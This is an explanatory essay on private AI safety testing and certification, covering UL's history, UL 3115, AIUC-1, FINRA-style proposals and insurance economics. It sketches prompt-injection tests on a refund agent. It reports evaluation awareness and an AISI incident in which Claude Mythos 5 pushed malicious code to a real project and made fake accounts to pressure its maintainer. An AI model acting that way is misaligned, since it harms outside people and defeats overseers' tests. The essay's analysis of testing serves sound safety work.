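# An "Underwriters Laboratories for AI": private safety testing and certification

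## How Underwriters Laboratories works and who wants one for AI

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American organization that tests products for safety and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. William Henry Merrill Jr., an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers worried about electric wiring. An "Underwriters Laboratories for AI" would be a private body that tests AI systems against written safety requirements and issues certificates that customers and insurers could rely on. Several groups now want to build one, but they want to copy different parts of UL's approach.

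A *standard* is a written set of requirements for a product or system. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that a product meets the standard, often with a mark to show it. An *audit* is an outside examination of how a company works, including its records and controls, and it can result in a certificate or just a report. A *licence* is a government's permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. UL writes standards and certifies products, but it cannot forbid anyone to sell a product.

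### Why fire insurers paid for a laboratory

American fire insurers had a net underwriting loss of nearly $80 million between 1860 and 1907, according to Crawford and Goh (2025) in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*. Electricity added a hazard that insurers did not understand. The organizers of the 1893 Chicago World's Fair had run miles of new wiring behind façades of plaster and jute, and the companies due to insure the fair considered refusing.

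They sent for Merrill, who was inspecting electrical installations in Boston for an insurers' association. Merrill had already urged the association to test equipment before it reached the public, but the association had refused. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, Merrill followed the fire patrols around the Chicago site and reviewed the wiring and exhibits, and the insurers wrote the policies "at least in part" because of those inspections.

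Two regional insurers' groups, the Chicago Underwriters' Association and the Western Insurance Union, put up the first money for a permanent laboratory, and some makers of electrical equipment backed it too. It occupied a room, also used as a hayloft, above a fire patrol station. The equipment cost $350, according to Brady's *129 Years*. Merrill signed the first test report on 24 March 1894. It covered an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof and non-absorbent, and Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbent. The report was right about fire, but nobody had asked the laboratory to test whether asbestos was dangerous to inhale, and it later turned out to kill people who inhaled it. A certificate that covers one kind of harm doesn't show that a product is safe in other ways.

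In 1895 Merrill's small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' trade association, began contributing, and the laboratory incorporated in Illinois in 1901.

### From sample to mark

UL started without a rulebook, and its engineers developed minimum requirements for products such as electric irons and roofing materials by testing the same kinds of product repeatedly. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a body of fire-safety experts, also helped set the rules. It used UL's test data in its codes, and Merrill told its members in 1914 that UL approved goods under "your standards". By the 1920s UL had printed its own standards, and the first volume ran to more than 500 pages.

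In about 1916, once UL had a standard for a type of product, a manufacturer applied with a description of its device, and UL replied with the number and sizes of samples it wanted. Engineers then tested the samples to find the point at which they failed. They blew some things up, corroded others, heated and dropped safes, and subjected roofing to flame and an artificial hurricane. The work took a month on average and sometimes six. About half of the products passed. UL charged its fee either way and refused to advise manufacturers on how to fix products that failed, but a manufacturer could read the standard, change the design and try again.

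A council of outside experts then had to approve the report. In 1914 the council had 22 members, including the director of the US Bureau of Standards. After it approved the report, UL announced the result in a bulletin to its branch offices and subscribing insurers. The product then had what is now called a listing.

Merrill cared most about what came next, the follow-up inspection, which checks that goods leaving the factory still match the sample. The 1914 address, which Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, is blunt on the point: "A laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient." Inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and attached labels only to goods that corresponded to the approved sample. Sixty per cent of UL's work by then took place outside its own plant. In some industries UL also collected articles that had been in use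 for long periods, retested them, and kept monthly tallies of their faults. Merrill called it a fallacy to judge a large output by tests on one sample. (UL's own history dates the label service to 1906; Merrill's remark that it was nine years old points to about 1905.)

### Why a voluntary mark was hard to refuse

Insurers, who paid for fire losses, pressed manufacturers to go to UL, though no general law required it. Crawford and Goh report that by 1875 members of the National Board collected over 90 per cent of American insurance premiums, so insurers covering nearly the whole market paid attention to a laboratory the Board backed.

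Building codes also encouraged the use of certified products. The Board published a model building code in 1905, and a committee of its experts inspected 55 large cities and told them what to fix. Within eighteen months of the committee's first report, 43 of the cities had spent $5 million on their fire defences. Gregory Allen explains why governments adopt model codes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, but they almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the code and set prices accordingly. A manufacturer could still sell an unmarked switch, but its customers had to satisfy an insurer and often a building inspector.

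Shoppers also came to trust the label. UL issued fifty million labels a year in 1915 and fifty million a month by 1923. The number of fires this prevented is harder to estimate. American home fires fell from over 750,000 in 1980 to just over 350,000 in 2023. Crawford and Goh credit much of that drop to codes, materials and safety standards, but the figure doesn't separate UL's contribution from everyone else's.

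In 1917 UL split financially from the National Board and from then on supported itself by charging manufacturers. The Board feared being drawn into lawsuits over UL's verdicts, and Merrill wanted UL free of what outsiders took to be the insurers' agenda. Sources differ somewhat on how much the insurers had been paying. Crawford and Goh describe a large annual cost to the Board and a UL budget of $300,000 by 1916. Merrill, however, complained that the accounts contradicted press notices about large annual contributions, and put the Board's total contribution at a quarter of a million dollars. If both figures are roughly right, fees were already covering most of UL's costs before the split.

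For a little over twenty years, insurers paid UL to protect their own money, which is the arrangement people usually have in mind. Since then, for more than a century, UL has taken its fees from the companies whose products it judges.

The organization has since divided again. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes three bodies that grew out of the original laboratory. Two are nonprofits: UL Research Institutes, which works on safety science, and UL Standards & Engagement, which works on standards. The third, UL Solutions, is a listed company that sells testing and certification.

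### Proposals to build one for AI

In comments to the US standards agency NIST, UL (2021) wrote that its "usual prescriptive approach" was "not practical" for autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles. It explained that the behaviour of AI systems depends on training data and other inputs, and can shift in ways that designers do not expect. Under UL 4600, its 2020 standard for autonomous products, the manufacturer instead provides a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in defined conditions. An independent reviewer then checks the safety case.

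The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) were more confident when they launched it in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, had been an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that their pitch cited Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, UL, and the crash tests that car insurers developed. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," Kvist told Goldman. For AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as issuing refunds), AIUC offers a standard called AIUC-1 together with audits that try to make the agent fail and liability insurance.

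Like UL, AIUC relies on insurers' interest in preventing losses, but its structure is different. Merrill's backers paid for a separate laboratory that did not sell insurance, whereas AIUC, which is funded by venture capital, handles both the standard and the insurance.

Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the idea of the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to verify that AI systems meet set safety outcomes. Legislators in Ohio introduced a bill along these lines in December 2025, and Connecticut enacted a pilot in June 2026. IVOs resemble UL in using private experts and technical criteria, but they need a government licence, whereas Merrill needed only a corporate charter from Illinois and the goodwill of insurers to found UL.

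*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) makes a much broader proposal. Its authors include Kvist and Dattani, Bri Treece of Fathom, researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. The paper names UL as one of several precedents for an eight-part "insurance stack", made up of standards, incident data, catastrophe modelling, contract design, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. On this view, a UL for AI would be necessary but far from sufficient. The paper argues that with all eight parts in place, insurers could offer AI coverage with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030.

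In a paper that followed, Allen argues that testers will remain useful after the market matures, because a company will always know more about its AI than its insurer does, just as a building's owner will always know more about its wiring than the fire insurer does. Allen points out that UL is more than 130 years old.

These proposals come from a fairly small circle. Fathom paid for Allen's paper, which recommends licensing the kind of verifier Fathom invented, and AIUC's founders helped write the July report, which argues for their line of business. The proposals could still be right, and history supports much of what Allen says about permanence. It gives less support to the hope that insurers will drive AI testing and certification. In Merrill's day, insurers covering most of the market belonged to one national board, and they had years of fire losses to study. AI insurers don't yet have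 such a board or loss record, and many are asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies altogether.

### The rival model from Wall Street

The leaders of the big AI companies have mostly cited a different precedent. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator that US brokerage firms pay for. FINRA can fine and expel its members because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, backs its authority.

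As Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes the plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing before release. The tests would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved themselves, every frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States, whatever its country of origin. Industry would fund the work, and independent members would hold a majority on the board. (Accounts differ on the timing: Axios has developers sharing models "up to" 30 days ahead, while Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, has "at least" 30.)

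Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. The objections concerned FINRA's record as much as AI. Kahn cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay the fines than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting's analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG's count may be biased because it advises law firms that sue brokers, but it is still striking that FINRA labeled none. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start and asked for a precise timetable to make testing mandatory.

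In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) considered the FINRA model reasonable but thought the details were dangerous. They want the people who define "safe" to take no money from AI companies, which could pay for shared testing tools instead. They also want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. Their reason is that a result for one model on one day goes out of date when the model changes, which is much the same point Merrill made about electrical fittings in 1914.

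For a few weeks it looked as though Washington might adopt the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal. Nobody had settled how to fund the regulator, which tests it would run, or what the SEC would do.

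OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its organizers have not said how it would enforce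 any of this.

Government licensing is the third possibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block unsafe models. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise argues that government must ultimately set mandatory standards, because those who might gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them.

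| Model | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Is passing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL | UL, with insurers and fire-safety bodies | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | No, but insurers and building codes push for it |
| Fathom's IVOs | The state sets outcomes; licensed private verifiers set technical criteria | The AI company | No, in Connecticut's pilot |
| Hassabis plan | A standards body under federal oversight | AI companies | Voluntary first, then required for US release |
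| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The new body, which three AI companies are founding | Not announced | Not announced |
| FAA-style agency | Government | Not specified | Yes |

Without the SEC or some equivalent behind it, the Standards Authority could not make developers obey it the way FINRA makes brokers obey. A developer that disliked its findings could presumably leave. The companies' plan is therefore closer to UL than to FINRA, its supposed model, but it lacks the fire insurers and building codes that made Merrill's label hard to refuse.

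## How an AI system would be tested and certified

UL Solutions already sells a certificate for AI products, UL 3115, and AIUC already sells one for AI agents only, AIUC-1. UL's evaluators work mainly from documents the customer sends, whereas AIUC attacks the agent and records how it responds.

### UL 3115 relies on the maker's evidence

UL Solutions (2025) published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 and launched the certification service three days later. The document is an "Outline of Investigation", UL's term for criteria it writes for a new technology with no established UL standard. UL can revise an outline quickly and may later turn it into a standard.

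UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples of covered products ranging from circuit breakers and heating controls to customer-service applications built on large language models. UL applies the outline alongside the standard for the type of product, so an AI-controlled circuit breaker would presumably have to meet the ordinary circuit-breaker rules too. The requirements fall into three groups: technical (such as robustness and risk management), ethical (bias and privacy) and governance (such as data collection, documentation and how the company manages the product over its life).

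The customer and UL first agree on the product's intended use, its AI functions and the requirements that apply. The customer then submits documents showing how it built the system. Evaluators examine the user interface, including any control that lets a person override the AI, and review the customer's risk management and its evidence on design, testing and cybersecurity. They report their findings, help the customer fix problems (help that Merrill's laboratory refused to give), and decide whether to certify the product. A product that passes may carry the UL Mark.

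It isn't entirely clear how much testing UL does itself. In UL Solutions' interview *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in May that the service ran entirely on document review and that "physical testing is not taking place", but a few answers later said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". Most likely, evaluators check the records of tests the customer ran. *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, an undated UL Solutions case study, also mentions "targeted technical examination", but it concerns a product that UL had certified by March, so it isn't evidence that the service changed after Slone spoke.

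UL Solutions (2026) announced on 12 March that this product was one of the first two to pass. Omniconn Platform 4.0 helps run large buildings. It might detect that sun-facing rooms are warming faster than usual and recommend more cooling, which an operator can approve, change or decline. The other was an agent in Qcells' energy management system for data centres, which forecasts power supply and demand and advises operators. Both do a fairly narrow job with people in control, and neither is much like a chatbot that deals with the public.

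Document review can still improve a product. Omniconn reported that the evaluation made it write down who was responsible for decisions about AI risk and how it told operators about the AI's limitations. This account comes from UL's own marketing, but it is plausible, since many companies never write these things down until an outsider asks. But someone reviewing documents will struggle to find a fault that the maker never looked for. Merrill, by contrast, exposed the false claim about asbestos paper by testing a sample.

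### AIUC-1 adds attacks on the agent

AIUC-1 has six categories of requirements: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, security includes defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. Reliability includes tests for invented answers and unauthorized use of tools. Accountability includes who approves the system and what the company will do when it fails.

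Counts of AIUC-1's requirements vary. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a compliance service, gives 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* gives 49 controls for the January 2026 version. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which may explain some of the difference. A buyer should therefore ask which version a company passed.

An outside auditor first establishes which agent is being assessed and how it works. According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, the auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can receive a certificate. This is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. AIUC does the technical testing itself, and the auditor collects the other evidence and writes the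 report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the auditor checks governance, policies, processes and operational controls. A company that already has AI governance in place may finish in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

The audit happens once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter. This is the closest either scheme comes to Merrill's follow-up inspections. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that companies can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. CompliancePoint's summary supports this, since it lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

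AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Zeltser contrasts this with SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's controls, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA had since partnered with AIUC on a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA's name may reassure buyers who have never heard of AIUC, but it doesn't improve the underlying tests.

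### Testing an agent that issues refunds

Suppose a retailer wants to certify a customer-service agent that runs on a language model rented from a developer. The agent can look up orders, read customers' messages and attachments, and send refunds of up to $200 through a payment tool. The retailer allows refunds within 30 days of delivery.

Testers would probably begin with ordinary requests, such as a valid claim, a claim on day 31 and a claim for an order that doesn't exist. They would then attack the agent, for example by posing as the store's manager, asking for another customer's address, or claiming the same refund in two conversations at once. They might also send a photograph of a broken lamp with small text in the corner that reads "approve this claim". Testers need to check the payment records as well as the conversation, because an agent can refuse a refund in its reply and send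 the money anyway.

The auditor would check who can raise the $200 limit, who can switch the agent off, and whether the retailer could work out from the logs how a bad refund happened.

Suppose the agent passes all 5,000 attempts. If its true failure rate is *p*, and each attempt is an independent draw from the conversations it will have in use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^5,000. That chance drops below 5 per cent once *p* is above roughly 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But at 0.06 per cent, a retailer with 200,000 conversations a month would still have 120 failures a month.

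The assumptions are also generous. If the testers wrote 50 attacks and reworded each one 100 times, and the rewording made little difference, they in effect ran about 50 trials, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 6 per cent. Fraudsters also don't pick their words at random. Someone who finds a message that works will send it again and perhaps post it online, and the average failure rate in the laboratory is then a poor guide to how often the system will fail in use.

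A pass rate is useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same attacks, and a low pass rate is a good reason to keep the agent away from customers. A high pass rate shows that the agent withstood the attacks the testers thought of. The retailer can't use it to predict how much money the agent will lose next year, partly because a wrongful $5 refund and a wrongful $200 refund each count as one failure.

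The result also applies only to the agent that the testers saw. At least four kinds of change should void the certificate until someone has repeated the relevant tests:

| Change | Why the old result no longer holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the old one | It may respond differently to any of the attacks | All of the agent's behaviour |
| A new tool, such as one that edits bank details | The agent can now do a kind of harm that nobody tested | Attacks on the new tool, alone and combined with the old ones |
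| Wider permissions, such as refunds of up to $2,000 | The same mistake can cost ten times as much | Refund attacks, with a stricter pass mark, and approval controls |
| A new source of text, such as customers' emails | Attackers have another place to hide instructions | Prompt injection |

A new greeting or a corrected spelling mistake shouldn't require full retesting, though a short automatic test would be a sensible precaution. Some changes, such as a rewritten refund policy, are harder to judge, and a standard would need to specify who decides whether they require retesting.

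UL's stated approach is strict. Slone said certification applies to a specific version and use at a particular time, and UL stresses continued monitoring and recertification. Under AIUC-1, a retailer that switched models the day after a quarterly test might wait almost three months for the next test. Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the applicant chooses what to submit.

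### Why a model is harder to certify than a toaster

A general-purpose AI model doesn't have a short list of known faults, as a toaster does. A toaster's design is fixed, and engineers know that it can overheat or that its wiring can give someone a shock. An AI model's developer may update it several times a year, and the same model can answer shoppers' questions in one product and run commands on a company's servers in another.

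Unlike a toaster, an AI model can sometimes also detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models recognising a test and changing their behaviour as a result. There is evidence that this is common. Anthropic published figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states during simulated audits, and in 43 per cent of the transcripts it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32 per cent. A certifier would need to know whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, and by how much, but cheema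 complains that Anthropic gave little indication of either.

An incident at AISI shows why the direction matters. In July 2026 the institute was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

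AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation for AISI. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. The model behaved badly after wrongly concluding that real people were part of a test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well because it has noticed one.

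XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models did better. The organizations disagreed about why. Training might have improved the newer models, or the models might have detected that they were being watched. A certifier with the same results would need to know which explanation was right before giving the newer models a better grade, because models that behave well only when watched may behave worse with real customers.

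Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to have believed that nothing was real. That seems right for a certifier too, since the same behaviour would harm people whatever the model believed. They also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore have to see what the refund agent does with the payment tool, not just ask it what the refund policy is.

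More realistic tests can reduce the problem. AISI has built software that realistically simulates the working conditions of a coding agent inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could distinguish tests from real use. A certifier of ordinary products has an advantage because it can compare an agent's behaviour in tests with logs of its dealings with real customers. UL's retests of used goods served a similar purpose.

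### Certifying one product for one job

Supporters of certification can accept most of this and still defend a narrower certificate. Slone said that UL assesses how a specific product or model behaves in a specific context, and that its role is "not to declare AI 'safe' in a broad sense". The retailer needs to know whether this agent, with these tools, will give away money or customers' data, not whether the language model could help someone attack a power station.

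A narrow product also lets engineers put limits outside the model. The payment system can reject any refund over $200, or any second refund on the same order, whatever the model outputs. These limits are ordinary software with a fixed design, so testers can check them much as they check a fuse. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that the test environment has to prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

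I find this reply persuasive for the refund agent, up to a point.

The cap stops a $2,000 mistake, but it doesn't prevent a thousand wrongful refunds of $199 to different customers, or stop the agent from giving a customer false information about their rights. The reply is much weaker for a frontier model sold for almost any purpose, because there is no single use to test and nobody can list all the tools that customers will connect to it.

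### Two earlier attempts to copy UL

Computer security experts had the same idea in the 1990s. In 1999 John Tan of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, proposed independent testing of security products in an essay called *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories*. Buyers at the time had to rely mostly on sellers' claims. No such laboratory followed, and L0pht merged into a security consultancy the next year.

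Peiter Zatko, another member of L0pht, revived the idea in 2015 and founded the nonprofit Cyber Independent Testing Lab with Sarah Zatko. The lab automatically checked finished software for standard defences, without needing the makers' cooperation or money. In 2018 it examined 28 home routers and found that their makers had neglected many basic defences. A year later it studied thousands of versions of the software inside connected devices, going back about fifteen years, and found little overall improvement.

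The lab showed that outsiders could compare software cheaply and in bulk, but its scores never became a mark that makers needed in order to sell. Software companies could disclaim much of their liability in their licences, and no equivalent of the fire insurers or building inspectors insisted on a good score. Testing also faced a familiar technical problem, because each update changed the product and a program with every standard defence could still contain a serious flaw.

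The health-care version had more powerful supporters. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published by Nigam Shah and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, proposed laboratories that would test medical AI on shared data and help hospitals monitor it. Two of the co-authors were federal officials, one from the Food and Drug Administration and one who led the government's work on health technology. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members included large hospital systems and technology companies, took up the plan. In 2024 it produced a draft scheme for certifying laboratories and a draft "model card", a short summary of what a product does and how well it works.

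A medical AI model that works in one hospital can fail in another. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found that it missed about two-thirds of their hospital's sepsis patients. A central laboratory could catch a product that performed badly everywhere, but each hospital would still have to test other products on its own patients, and small hospitals often lack the staff to do so.

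Political opposition did more to stop the plan than statistical problems did. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that big hospital systems and technology companies could end up judging smaller competitors, and the two federal officials left the coalition's board. In 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, publicly opposed giving the coalition a regulatory role. By then the coalition had shifted its effort from laboratories to model cards and guidance, some of it written with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals.

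## How insurers could make companies seek certification

Neither the computer security lab nor the health-care laboratories had backers like Merrill's fire insurers. Several current proposals count on insurers to fill that role for AI. An insurer could charge certified companies less for a policy or refuse to cover companies without a certificate.

### From a possible lawsuit to a lower premium

Insurers' influence over companies starts with liability, a legal duty to pay for harm. A company that courts won't hold responsible has little to insure, so it has little reason to care what an insurer thinks of its AI. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on California's AI policy (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025) that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

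Contracts shift much of this liability to the companies that use AI. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Other developers offer similar terms, though the largest protect customers against copyright claims. The retailer would want insurance because it might owe far more than it could recover from the developer if the refund agent gave thousands of shoppers' addresses to a thief.

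The insurer then has to set a price by estimating how likely a loss is and how large it would be, but it knows much less than the retailer about how carefully the agent was set up. This information asymmetry causes two problems. The riskiest companies are the keenest to buy cover (adverse selection), and any company may take less care once someone else pays for its mistakes (moral hazard). A test that the insurer trusts helps with both, because the insurer can charge careful companies less and require them to stay careful.

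Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careless and half are careful, and ignore the insurer's own costs and profit. A careless firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of a $5 million loss, so its expected loss is $100,000. A careful firm has a 1 per cent chance, so its expected loss is $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone the average, $75,000.

Now a tester offers a certificate for $20,000 a year, and only careful firms can pass. The insurer charges certified firms $50,000. A careful firm saves $25,000 on its premium and is $5,000 better off after paying for the test. The insurer also knows that the firms without certificates are careless, so it raises their premium.

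| Firm | Premium | Certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, before certificates exist | $75,000 | – | $75,000 |
| Careful, certified | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Careless, uncertified | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |

If no firm changes its behaviour, certification wastes money. One careful firm and one careless firm now pay $170,000 between them instead of $150,000, and the extra $20,000 goes to the tester while their expected losses stay the same. The certificate prevents harm only if careless firms become careful because of it. A careless firm that did so would cut its yearly bill from $100,000 to $70,000, so it would save money if the extra care cost less than $30,000 a year. Before the certificate existed, taking more care earned a firm no discount.

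The test also has to be hard for careless firms to pass. If they could all pass, the insurer would again charge everyone $75,000, and requiring the certificate for cover would only add $20,000 to every firm's costs.

### A thousand customers and one model

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 careful, certified firms. Each year it collects $50 million in premiums and expects ten losses totaling $50 million. If the firms' failures are unrelated, the number of losses stays fairly close to ten, and the insurer should see more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years.

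But suppose that all 1,000 firms rely on the same AI model, and that their losses come only from a fault in the model that hits every firm at once. Each firm still has a 1 per cent chance of a $5 million loss, the average cost is still $50 million a year, and every certificate is still accurate. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $5 billion in the other year, equal to a hundred years of premiums.

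Real customers fall between these extremes, but insurers worry a lot about the second. CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Testing customers one at a time doesn't remove this danger. A certifier could still help by recording which model each customer uses, so an insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on the same one.

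### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

So far, insurers have been more eager to exclude AI than to ask for certificates. An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published six forms for excluding generative AI. The broadest excludes any injury, property damage or advertising claim that arises out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how a contractor who used AI for a single estimate on an ordinary building job could have a later claim excluded.

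State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of requests for the exclusions from insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to reporting by The Information that PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* summarizes. Some exclusions took effect as early as January 2026. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level exclusion records up to the end of July, of which 2,369 were already in force, Rosanes reports. There are fewer insurers than records, since an insurer that files one form in 30 states presumably accounts for 30 records.

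Some insurers may never use the AI exclusions they have filed. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said that insurers were still weighing their options and that their decisions may not be clear until customers renew their policies. By November, insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it, according to Erin Kenneally, who was interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it stands to gain if they decide they need more.

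Only a policy that expressly covers AI gives an insurer both AI losses to prevent and a premium to adjust for certified companies. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless firms alike, and it leaves the insurer with no AI losses to prevent and so no reason to pay for a laboratory. Older policies that don't mention AI are not much better, because the insurer may have to pay for an AI loss but never set a price for that risk, so it has no discount to offer. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in this "silent" cover.

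A few specialists sell such policies. Munich Re has offered one since 2018. It agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI does worse. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as invented answers. AIUC, which sells insurance alongside its AIUC-1 standard, covers up to $50 million and counts ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, among its policyholders. AIUC's arrangement is close to the one in the worked example, but knowing that ElevenLabs is insured doesn't tell us how much a certificate lowers the premium or whether the company became more careful to get one.

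These limits may be enough for the retailer, but they are small for a frontier developer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. And a retailer that rents its model might not qualify for AXA XL's AI cover, which is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models and excludes users of services such as ChatGPT.

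### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI and found three especially troublesome.

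| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI | Among the worst three? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Without systematic checks, insurers can't tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | One fault could disrupt many companies or a critical service | Yes |
| Average loss | Misinformation or a regulator's fine can be very expensive | Yes |
| Frequency of losses | There is little data, and risks differ from one use to the next | No |
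| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check the AI or how the customer manages it | Yes |
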